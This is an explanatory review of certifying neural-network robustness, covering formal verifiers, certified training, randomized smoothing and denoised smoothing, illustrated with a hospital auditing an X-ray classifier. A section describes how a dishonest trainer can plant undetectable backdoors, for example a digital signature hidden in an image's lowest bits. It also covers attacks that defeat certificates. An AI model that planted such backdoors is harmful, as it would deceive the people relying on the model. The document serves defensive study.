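| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit per problem | Problems α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
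| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden units and five inputs, like the one that could take Reluplex hours to check. VGG-16 is a full-size image classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to the whole image, so proving all 18 does not mean that VGG-16 is robust at the usual radii.

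A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are nearly two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the test's designers had removed most inputs with adversarial examples, so the test would seldom reveal false proofs. The organizers also penalized ten of ACT's answers elsewhere.

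Relaxation proves far fewer properties without branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues include a simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and its slope-adjusting variant. This baseline proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison understates what relaxation can do, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests leave out images that plain CROWN can certify. On a set of malware classifiers, the baseline settled 149 of 150 problems.

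Linear bounds can now also be computed for larger networks. Singh and colleagues used Scepter to run DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, on a ResNet-50 with 2.94 million units and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. None of the earlier DeepPoly programs they tested could finish analyzing either network, and the largest network that any of them completed had about 968,000 units. Even when the computation finishes, the bounds may still be too loose to provide a certificate.

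Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94 answers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Training a model to be provable

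A verifier can prove that a network is robust only on inputs where it actually is. If the company handed over an undefended X-ray classifier, the hospital's verifier would mostly find counterexamples. The CIFAR-100 networks in the contest are easier to certify because their developers trained them with CROWN. Certified training, adversarial training and training on noisy inputs all make a model more robust by changing its weights.

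Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. Interval bound propagation is popular for this because it takes little more computation than running the network a few times. In the small network above, the interval bound is 0.9 − 1.1w, where w is the size of the last layer's second weight, currently 0.5. The bound's gradient with respect to w is −1.1, so training would make w smaller. Reducing w to 0.4 makes the network more robust, raising the true minimum from 0.65 to 0.70, and makes the proof easier, raising the interval bound from 0.35 to 0.46.

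Training a network for certification lowers its accuracy on clean images. For another of the 2026 tests, a contest organizer trained six image classifiers with a method that combines adversarial examples and interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the standard-width network classified 83.54% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%. At 8/255, its clean accuracy was 57.19% and its certified accuracy was 35.49%. An undefended network classifies about 95% of clean images correctly.

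With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 test images across the six networks. At 2/255, a wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, lower than the standard network's, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the standard one. The wider network might therefore be just as robust, but with less of its robustness proved.

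Adversarial training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the error J on the worst change that an attack can find:

minimize over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training requires the gradient with respect to the image to construct the attack, and the gradient with respect to the parameters θ to adjust the network. A verifier may still return "unknown" for many of the trained network's inputs, because this training does not tighten the verifier's bounds.

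In a simpler method, the developer adds random noise to each training image and keeps its label, so that the network learns to recognize noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers this way for randomized smoothing, which computes a certificate without the weights but needs a model that labels noisy copies of an input correctly. A classifier trained without noise often mislabels these copies, which makes the certified radius small or zero.

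A defender without the parameters therefore cannot run the procedure that proves robustness or the training that would make the model robust enough for a proof. Permission to read the weights would restore only the proof procedure. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out that the lack of gradients also hampers a defender who leaves the target model unchanged and trains a denoiser in front of it. The defender needs the gradient of the target model's output with respect to its input to learn how to change the denoiser so that the final answer stays stable.

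The company could itself retrain its classifier with certified training, run a verifier on the hospital's X-rays and report the certified radii. Cryptographic versions of CROWN would let it prove the result to the hospital while keeping the weights secret.

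## What can be certified through queries alone

A defender with query-only access can certify a majority vote over a classifier's answers to noisy copies of the input, but it cannot certify an arbitrary classifier itself, however many queries it sends. The number of queries limits the radius the defender can certify for the vote, so the price per query affects how large a radius is practical.

### Why queries cannot certify the raw model

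The small network with a hidden dip in its margin gave the same five answers as the network without one. Every test of this kind has the same problem. Suppose the hospital sends any finite number of altered copies of an X-ray, all within the radius, and the company's model f answers "healthy" each time. Let p be an image within the radius that the hospital did not send, and let f′ be a model that agrees with f everywhere except at p, where it answers "collapsed lung". The hospital would have received the same answers from f′, even if it chose each query based on earlier answers. A procedure that certifies f would therefore wrongly certify f′ too.

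Random queries help only if one of them hits p. Image files store whole-number colour levels, so the number of images within the radius is finite, but it is far too large for the hospital to try them all. If an attacker may change each colour value by at most one level, a 224 by 224 picture has 3^150,528 possible versions, a number with 71,821 digits.

In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) formally studied a third-party certifier that has sample inputs and can query a model for labels. The certifier must estimate how often the model is wrong or can be made to change its answer by a small alteration to the input, within a set radius. They proved that no such certifier exists for a very simple family of models, each of which answers 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. This holds even if the certifier may also count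 an input as vulnerable when the nearest label change lies slightly outside the radius.

Queries alone can certify robustness if the defender knows that the model is simple. Suppose a classifier divides the plane by a straight line, and the attacker may move a point anywhere within a diamond around it. Five queries, one at the point and one at each corner, determine whether any allowed move changes the label, because a line that cuts off any part of the diamond also cuts off a corner. If the attacker may move the point within a disc instead, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can cut off an arbitrarily thin sliver. A finite number is enough if the defender allows a 1% error in the radius. Then 23 evenly spaced queries on a circle 1% larger form a polygon that encloses the disc, and if they all get the same label as the centre, the line misses the disc.

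Such knowledge has to be exact. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many labelled examples it takes to prove that a circuit computes the intended function. The circuits have n yes-or-no inputs and are built from threshold gates, which output "yes" when the weighted sum of their inputs passes a set level. Some functions need only a moderate number of examples if the circuit is known to have at most s gates, but every one of these functions can need all 2ⁿ possible inputs as examples if the circuit might have s + 1. With 30 inputs, that is more than a billion examples. So many are needed because the extra gate can detect one particular input and force the wrong output there, and each example rules out only one such circuit. The paper proves a similar result for transformers,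 the networks behind most language models, with one additional attention head and six additional internal coordinates.

The same obstacle applies to a robustness certificate, even though that question is about a whole function and a certificate covers only the surroundings of one input. The hospital does not know the exact size of the company's network, let alone whether it is simple enough for a few queries to determine it.

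### Undetectable backdoors

An attacker who does not know the point p is no more likely to find it than the hospital is, but the party that built f′ could know it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can build a classifier with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer could then, for a fee, tell applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

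One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs beside the original classifier and treats one part of the input as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker outputs whatever the trainer wants. Otherwise, the classifier answers as usual.

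The signature could be stored in the lowest bits of an X-ray's colour values. The widely used scheme Ed25519 produces 512-bit signatures, and writing one into 512 colour values changes each by at most one level out of 255. The ℓ2 norm of the change is therefore at most 0.09, well within the usual radius of 0.5. Every X-ray would then have an adversarial example nearby, yet a hospital without the key could query the model for years without finding one.

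The guarantee holds if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The guarantee applies only to defenders with realistic computing power, because an unlimited search would eventually find a valid signature.

A second kind of backdoor is hard to detect even for a defender who has all the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It works for random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The dishonest trainer runs the method faithfully but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature and therefore changes the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would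 require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption. These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone can work out the key from one altered input and its original.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a "significant roadblock" to certifying robustness. Suppose an ideal training method produced only models without adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could produce a model that has an adversarial example for every input, yet that no efficient test can distinguish from the ideal models. A fast and sound verifier that certified the ideal models would distinguish them from the dishonest one, so no such verifier can exist for models that admit an undetectable backdoor. White-box certificates for other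 networks still hold. If CROWN proves that a model's answer to an input is stable within a given radius, no backdoor trigger within that radius can change the answer.

Later papers have questioned how far the results reach. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes deep networks trained in the ordinary way. Other researchers have extended white-box backdoors to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that Goldwasser and colleagues never showed that the key gives its holder more power than ordinary attacks do. The objection is reasonable for an undefended X-ray classifier,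 since ordinary attacks already reduced its accuracy to zero, but a backdoor would matter more in a model that the company sold as robust.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) narrowed the defender's task to deciding whether one particular input triggers a backdoor, rather than judging the whole model. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender with unlimited computing time can use the model's answers on other random inputs to predict what its answer to the suspicious input should be, repeat this several times, and compare the majority prediction with the model's actual answer. This works when the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs relative to the complexity of the model family. For defenders with limited computing time, they proved under cryptographic assumptions that no method works for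 all circuits of moderate size. They also describe work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan in which a defender uses only queries to replace a suspect model's answer with a reliable one. That method covers functions that are close to linear or to polynomial, which leaves out most image classifiers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise to the input and averaging the model's answers, which does not require detecting the backdoor. Their analysis holds for any model, even a malicious one, but the defender needs to know how large a change to the input the backdoor uses. A trainer who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that requires larger changes.

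### Certifying a majority vote instead

Randomized smoothing uses the same idea to produce certificates. For arbitrary classifiers, as *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains, a defender can verify a smoothed version g in place of the original f:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation means that each colour value has its own random number added to it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.25, a typical value moves by about 64 levels out of 255, so the noisy picture looks very grainy. The defender chooses one σ for all inputs.

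The trick with the unqueried point no longer works, because random noise will almost never land on one chosen image. If f and f′ differ only on images that the noise hits once in a million draws, the probability of each class differs by at most one in a million, and g gives the same answer for both unless the vote is almost exactly tied. Noise at σ = 0.25 would also scramble a signature hidden in the lowest bits, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make a signature survive some noise if the trainer may make larger changes to the input.

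Cohen and colleagues proved how far g's answer is guaranteed to extend. Let A be the most likely class under noise, p_A a lower bound on its probability, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other class. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and with the lead of the winning class. The theorem holds for any f, including one that gives random outputs.

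The X-ray classifier has two classes, so p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the classifier would label at least 90% of noisy copies "healthy" at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32. At 99% it is 0.58. With more classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's probability. A top class with 60% has a radius of 0.06 if one other class has the remaining 40%, but 0.19 if no other class has more than 10%.

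### Why the radius holds

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The hospital knows that f returns A for at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, every noisy copy shifts by δ too. The distributions of noisy copies before and after the shift overlap, so the share classified as A cannot differ much between them. The proof has to bound how far that share could fall in the worst case.

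The worst f answers A exactly where noisy copies of the original are most common relative to noisy copies of the shifted image. Those places lie on the side facing away from the attack, so the boundary of this f is a flat surface at right angles to δ. Only the position along δ then matters, and along any single direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. To collect a share p of the original cloud, f has to answer A up to a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in the direction of the attack. The attack moves the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to that boundary, which leaves A with the share

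Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ converts positions back into probabilities. Class A still wins as long as this share is above one half, which means ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a change of size 0.2 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes, and a change of 0.32 could reduce it to 50%.

A defender who knows only the class probabilities cannot prove a larger ℓ2 radius, because the worst-case f could be the actual classifier. For a particular network, the nearest input that changes the answer may still be farther away, because real networks seldom have flat boundaries in exactly the worst direction.

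### The sampling algorithm

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The hospital would proceed as follows for one X-ray:

1. Send 100 noisy copies to the company and note the most common label. This label is the candidate answer.
2. Send n further copies with fresh noise and count how many receive the candidate label. In most of their experiments, n is 100,000.
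3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on the label's true probability. An error probability of α = 0.001 means that the bound is too high in at most 0.1% of cases.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two rounds use separate copies because reusing the first round's copies would make a label that happened to do well on them look more likely than it is. For the runner-up's probability, the algorithm uses one minus the bound, which is exact for two classes and conservative for more.

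Every step uses only the top label.

Suppose the model labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "healthy" at σ = 0.25. A label with a true probability of 97.6% would appear at least 990 times in about one of every thousand such tests, so the lower bound is 97.6% and the certified radius is just under 0.5. Ignoring sampling error and using the observed 99% would give a radius of 0.58.

If the hospital wants g's answer without a radius, it can use an algorithm that needs fewer queries. This algorithm sends n noisy copies and abstains unless the leading label is clearly ahead of the next one. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies it labelled 65% of images correctly. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an image, within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is almost tied.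 g's answer is still the same there, but a small sample cannot confirm it, so a radiologist would have to read more of the hospital's X-rays.

These results come from networks trained on noisy images. If a classifier was not trained this way, a defender without access to its parameters needs another method, such as a denoiser.

### Radius limits and the price of a certificate

Even a perfect vote earns only a limited radius. If all n copies receive the same label, the best available lower bound on its probability is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed

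R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The limits below are for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The costs assume a price of $1 per 1,000 images and include the 100 copies used to select the label.

| Copies in the second round, all agreeing | Lower bound on the label's probability | Largest certified radius (ℓ2) | Cost per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 | $0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | $1.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | $10.10 |
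| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | $100.10 |

The price is a round number to make conversion easy. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the minimum Google set in 2016, every cost would be halved. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would pay $40 a day for the first row and about $20,000 a day for the last.

Each tenfold increase in queries adds less to the certified radius than the one before. With a unanimous vote, 301 noisy copies are enough for a radius of 0.5, but a radius of 1.0 takes about 218,000. When the vote is not unanimous, extra queries soon stop helping. If 90% of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, the radius stays below 0.32 however many copies the hospital sends.

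Adding more noise raises the limit on the certified radius without requiring more queries, because the limit is proportional to σ. At σ = 0.5, the same 301 copies could certify a radius of 1.0. However, more noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers' ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Time is another constraint. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies on their own hardware, or about 900 copies a second. If the company's service accepted ten images a second, the hospital would wait nearly three hours for each X-ray.

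A defender does not have to certify every input. The hospital could certify a few hundred past X-rays to learn how often the wrapper is both right and robust, then use the algorithm that needs fewer queries for daily work and certify a new X-ray only when its diagnosis is in dispute. It would then know the certified accuracy on typical X-rays but not the certified radius for most new ones.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

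Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a quick test called ProxC. It accepts an image if the model's score for the chosen class is above a threshold on a single noisy copy. The guarantee comes from how they set the threshold, since a high score alone does not prove robustness.

The method calibrates its quick test on 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive later. It first runs full randomized smoothing once on each image to find which ones smoothing can certify at the desired radius. The quick test makes a dangerous error only when it accepts an image that smoothing could not certify. The method then adds one draw of noise to each image and chooses the lowest threshold at which the test accepts few enough of the uncertified images.

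The permitted number follows from the smoothing theorem. Suppose the defender wants at most 5% false approvals, meaning images that the test accepts although an attacker has changed the answer. An attacker can raise the chance that a noisy copy passes the test, so the defender has to aim lower on clean images, at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

for attacks of size r. At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5 this comes to 2.7%. The method adds one to the count of wrongly accepted images as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration images the test may accept at most 12 that smoothing could not certify. At r = 0.5 the target is 0.4%, which allows one. At r = 0.75 it is below 0.1%, and 500 images are too few to meet it even with none wrongly accepted.

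For each new image, the defender sends 50 noisy copies to choose the label by majority and one more for the quick test. That makes 51 queries, compared with 2,000 for the version of randomized smoothing that Zargarbashi and colleagues used for comparison. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, the results were:

| Radius (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Correct and accepted, ProxC | ProxC's measured false approvals |
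|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 41.12% | no result | no result |

ProxC keeps most of the accuracy at small radii but loses much of it at radius 0.5. A variant that uses up to 20,000 copies per image for calibration does better at large radii. With a vision transformer behind a denoiser, this variant accepted 38.9% of images at radius 0.75, while full smoothing certified 59.8%. Defenders can also use the quick test as a filter and run full smoothing only on the images it rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination averaged 829 queries per image and accepted 72.35% of images. Full smoothing certified slightly fewer, 70.06%, because the combined total includes false approvals.

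At $1 per 1,000 queries, the hospital would pay about 5 cents per X-ray with ProxC and $2 with full smoothing at 2,000 copies. Calibrating on 500 X-rays would cost about $1,000 once, which the hospital would recover after roughly 500 more. But a service that returns only labels would not work, because Zargarbashi and colleagues' test compares a class score with a threshold.

With this saving, the defender loses any guarantee about a particular image. Ordinary smoothing has at most a 0.1% chance of stating a wrong radius for any given image. ProxC limits false approvals to 5% on average over future images. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the test could approve a wrong answer for all 50 and still meet the 5% limit, as long as it made no mistakes on the healthy ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the risk can exceed the limit in rare classes. It can also exceed the limit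 when the choice of calibration images is unlucky, and they measured 5.79% in one test at radius zero.

The average also assumes that the images, before any tampering, resemble the calibration set. It covers an attacker who alters each image within the radius, but not one who chooses which images arrive. An outside clinic that wants unnecessary operations chooses which scans to send, so it could pick the kind on which the test is weakest. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend their method for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get a full certificate. The second use would suit a hospital better than relying on the quick test for a diagnosis.

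### When the certificate is valid

The hospital's wrapper adds noise to copies of each image and takes a majority vote over the predictions of the company's classifier. A smoothing certificate covers only results produced this way, so every image that needs protection has to pass through the wrapper, including images from partner clinics and from software that already connects directly to the company's service.

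The radius applies to the image as it is when the hospital adds the noise. If the hospital first shrinks an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee covers changes to the small version, and a given change to the original may be larger or smaller after shrinking. Any processing after the noise is added, such as the company rounding colour values, compressing the image or resizing it, does not affect the guarantee, because it counts as part of f in the theorem.

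The company's model has to stay the same while the hospital collects its votes. If the company installs a new version halfway through the 100,000 copies, the votes come from two different models, and the certificate may not hold for either. A later update also invalidates every earlier certificate, because the hospital's wrapper then contains a different f. The hospital could detect some updates by sending the same test images each morning and comparing the answers, but identical answers would not prove that the model was unchanged, for the same reason that queries cannot certify the raw model.

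The answers also have to be independent. Some services might store the answer to one image and return it for others that look nearly the same. All 100,000 votes could then repeat a single answer, and the hospital would compute a radius of 0.95 from what amounts to one query. The radius would also be unreliable if the service recognized the noisy copies and treated them differently from ordinary images. Smoothing protects against changes to the image within the radius, even if the model is badly built or backdoored, as long as the model is fixed and its owner doesn't change the answers at will.

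Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the noise is fresh, meaning that the attacker cannot see the random numbers before choosing how to change the image. An attacker who could predict them might search for an image on which that particular sample gives a misleading vote.

The 0.1% error probability applies to each certificate, so among 1,000 certified X-rays the hospital should expect up to one wrong radius. Repeating the procedure after an abstention raises the risk. With ten attempts at the same X-ray, the chance of a wrong certificate could reach 1%.

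### Certificates and security

A valid certificate can still mislead the people who rely on it. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers have to close several gaps before certificates are of practical use. It criticizes the lack of clear criteria for practitioners to judge certification schemes, and warns that users may expect too much of a "guaranteed" result. It also describes a "paradox of detection without distinction". The hospital computes a certificate for the image it receives, but the certificate does not show whether someone has already tampered with that image. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) had already made this point.

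*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attack alters an image in ways that are hard to see but larger than the certified radius, such as smooth shifts across the whole picture, to push it deep into the region of a wrong class. In one ImageNet example, a smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered image and certified it with a radius of 0.24, while the original had a radius of 0.13. Both certificates were correct, since the classifier's answer was constant within each radius. With the same radii, a hospital that accepted only X-rays certified above 0.2 would reject the genuine image and accept the altered one.

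The objection is weaker when the attacker makes only small changes. If the received X-ray has a certified radius above 0.2, every image within 0.2 of it gets the same answer. That includes the untouched original if the attacker changed it by no more than 0.2, so such tampering can't have changed the answer and the hospital doesn't need to know whether it happened. Zargarbashi and colleagues use certificates in this way. An attack that barely crosses the boundary between two classes leaves the image with a radius close to zero, which, according to *Et Tu Certifications*, would probably prompt a closer look.

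The certificate does not cover an attacker who can make changes larger than its radius without anyone noticing. Its value to the hospital therefore depends on how much an outside clinic could alter a scan before a radiologist or a file check caught it. If changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 5 would go unnoticed, a certificate at 0.5 rules out only the smallest attacks. The criteria that Cullen and colleagues ask for would have to connect the radius to an estimate of this limit, which the smoothing theorem cannot provide.

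## Adding a denoiser trained without the target model

If the hospital applied randomized smoothing directly to the company's classifier, most of its X-rays would get a tiny certified radius or none. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires the same label on at least 97.7% of noisy copies, and a classifier trained only on clean images mislabels so many noisy ones that it falls far below that threshold.

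Salman and colleagues measured the effect on a standard ResNet-50, a publicly available ImageNet classifier. With enough noise to certify a radius of 0.5, the majority vote was right on only 12% of clean images, and certified accuracy at that radius was 4%. On CIFAR-10, the majority vote of a standard ResNet-110 was right 10% of the time, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

Cohen and colleagues solved this problem by training the classifier on noisy images. The hospital cannot retrain the company's model, but it can remove most of the noise before the image reaches the model.

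### Denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues call their method denoised smoothing. It puts a denoiser D between the noise and the unchanged target model f:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(D(x + δ)) = c), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

For each X-ray, the hospital would make noisy copies, clean them with the denoiser on its own computers, send them to the company and take a majority vote of the returned labels. The smoothing theorem applies to D followed by f as a single classifier, so the radius formula stays the same. A bad denoiser makes the radius smaller or the answer wrong, but it cannot make a certificate false.

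Several older defenses also cleaned images before classifying them, but stronger attacks broke these defenses, which tried to remove the attacker's changes. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove random noise that the defender added from a known distribution.

The denoiser does not increase the number of queries, but it makes the copies look more alike. A service that reuses stored answers for similar images would therefore be more likely to reuse one copy's answer for another.

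### Reconstruction loss and stability loss

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers in two ways. The usual way is to minimize the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the denoised image and the original:

L_rec = average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²

Training this denoiser requires clean, unlabelled images and no access to the target model. But the reconstruction loss weights every colour value equally, so a denoiser may have a very small loss even if it blurs the thin edge of a collapsed lung and removes the detail the classifier needs.

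The stability loss measures whether the classifier still gives its original answer:

L_stab = average of −log F(D(x + δ))_f(x)

Here f(x) is the target's label for the clean image, and F(D(x + δ))_f(x) is the probability the target assigns to that label after the image has been noised and denoised. If the company's model labels a clean X-ray "collapsed lung" and assigns the same label a 90% probability on the denoised copy, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is 50%, the loss is 0.69.

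To reduce this loss, the defender needs to know how it changes with the denoiser's parameters θ. By the chain rule, with z = D(x + δ) as the denoised image,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂F · ∂F/∂z · ∂D/∂θ

The hospital can compute ∂D/∂θ because it owns the denoiser, and it can work out ∂L/∂F from the scores the company returns. The middle factor, ∂F/∂z, describes how each score responds to each colour value in the denoised image, and computing it requires the company's parameters.

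Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser without querying the target. They used gradients from surrogate models to train it to keep those models' predictions stable, then placed it in front of the target. This works to the extent that the noise the denoiser leaves behind affects the surrogates and the target similarly.

They also combined the two losses by training a denoiser on reconstruction and then fine-tuning it on stability. For ImageNet, the reconstruction stage took about 9 hours on four graphics processors, and fine-tuning took another 36 to 42 hours. They did not try training from scratch on the stability loss for ImageNet because of the computation required. Each noise level needed its own denoiser.

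Denoisers trained for stability produce worse-looking pictures than those trained for reconstruction. In one example, the stability-trained denoiser added strange artifacts to a photograph of an elephant that were absent when the reconstruction-trained denoiser was used. Certified accuracy was still higher with the stability-trained denoiser.

### What secrecy costs

Salman and colleagues compared four cases, using 10,000 noisy copies per image. For each radius, they reported the best certified accuracy across the noise levels and denoisers they tried.

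| Test | No denoiser | Denoiser trained on surrogates | Denoiser trained with the target's gradients | Classifier trained on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |

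The last column gives Salman and colleagues' figures for Cohen and colleagues' method. Cohen and colleagues themselves reported 49% for ImageNet at radius 0.5.

On ImageNet, a defender without the parameters lost only two percentage points compared with one who had them. The surrogates, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, closely resembled the target. They were smaller networks of the same family that recognize the same thousand classes, and they worked about equally well. Training a denoiser from scratch took too much compute, so both defenders fine-tuned one that had been trained for reconstruction. With more compute, the defender with white-box access might have gained a larger lead.

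On CIFAR-10, where training a denoiser from scratch was computationally feasible, keeping the target model private lowered certified accuracy by 11 percentage points at radius 0.25 and 21 at radius 0.5. A denoiser trained from scratch on the stability loss learns only from the classifier's outputs, so it can learn to produce images that suit one particular network. Without the target's gradients, Salman and colleagues trained it on 14 surrogates of different designs, and it needed that variety to work on the unseen ResNet-110. A denoiser first trained to reconstruct images needed only one surrogate. This suggests that reconstruction training makes a denoiser less dependent on the classifier it was trained with, although Salman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

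The gap between the surrogate-trained denoiser and a noise-trained classifier (last column) also differs between the datasets. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the gap was 21 points, and access to the target's gradients would have recovered only two of them. To recover the rest, the defender would need a better denoiser or permission to retrain the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, gradient access would have recovered 11 of the 14 points.

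### A test on four commercial services

Salman and colleagues also tried their method on image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon Web Services and Clarifai. They knew nothing about the networks behind these services. Each service returned a list of labels with confidence scores, and they took the highest-scoring label as the answer.

The experiment used 100 ImageNet images, with 100 noisy copies of each for certification at σ = 0.25. One denoiser was trained only to reconstruct ImageNet images. Three others were also fine-tuned, each with a different ResNet as the surrogate. On all four services, certified accuracy was higher with either kind of denoiser than without one, and the surrogate-trained denoisers generally did best.

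One pass through the 100 pictures takes about 10,000 queries, which cost $10 at $1 per 1,000. Salman and colleagues kept the test small to save money. With 100 pictures, a measured certified accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between denoisers or services could be due to chance. The main comparison also uses the best of the three surrogate-trained denoisers for each service. Because the best one was chosen on the same 100 pictures, that kind of denoiser looks slightly better than it is.

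The certified radii were small too. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of at most 0.375 at this noise level, so the test doesn't measure how many pictures could be certified at 0.5. In another test on Azure, 1,000 copies per picture gave higher certified accuracy than 100.

The test shows that a defender can put the same ready-made denoisers in front of four unknown models and obtain certificates from all of them. Because ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, which these services are built to recognize, the results don't show how well this would work for X-rays.

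### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman and colleagues used two ordinary denoisers and expected that better ones would improve their results. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, instead. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise of many strengths to pictures and having the network predict the noise or the clean picture. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over hundreds of steps.

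Carlini and colleagues used published diffusion models without further training. They needed neither the target's gradients nor a surrogate. Their procedure for one noisy copy is:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the step t in the diffusion model's noise schedule that matches this amount of noise, using σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ. The schedule's constant αₜ falls as the noise gets stronger.
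3. Multiply the noisy image by √αₜ, because the model learned from images scaled in this way.
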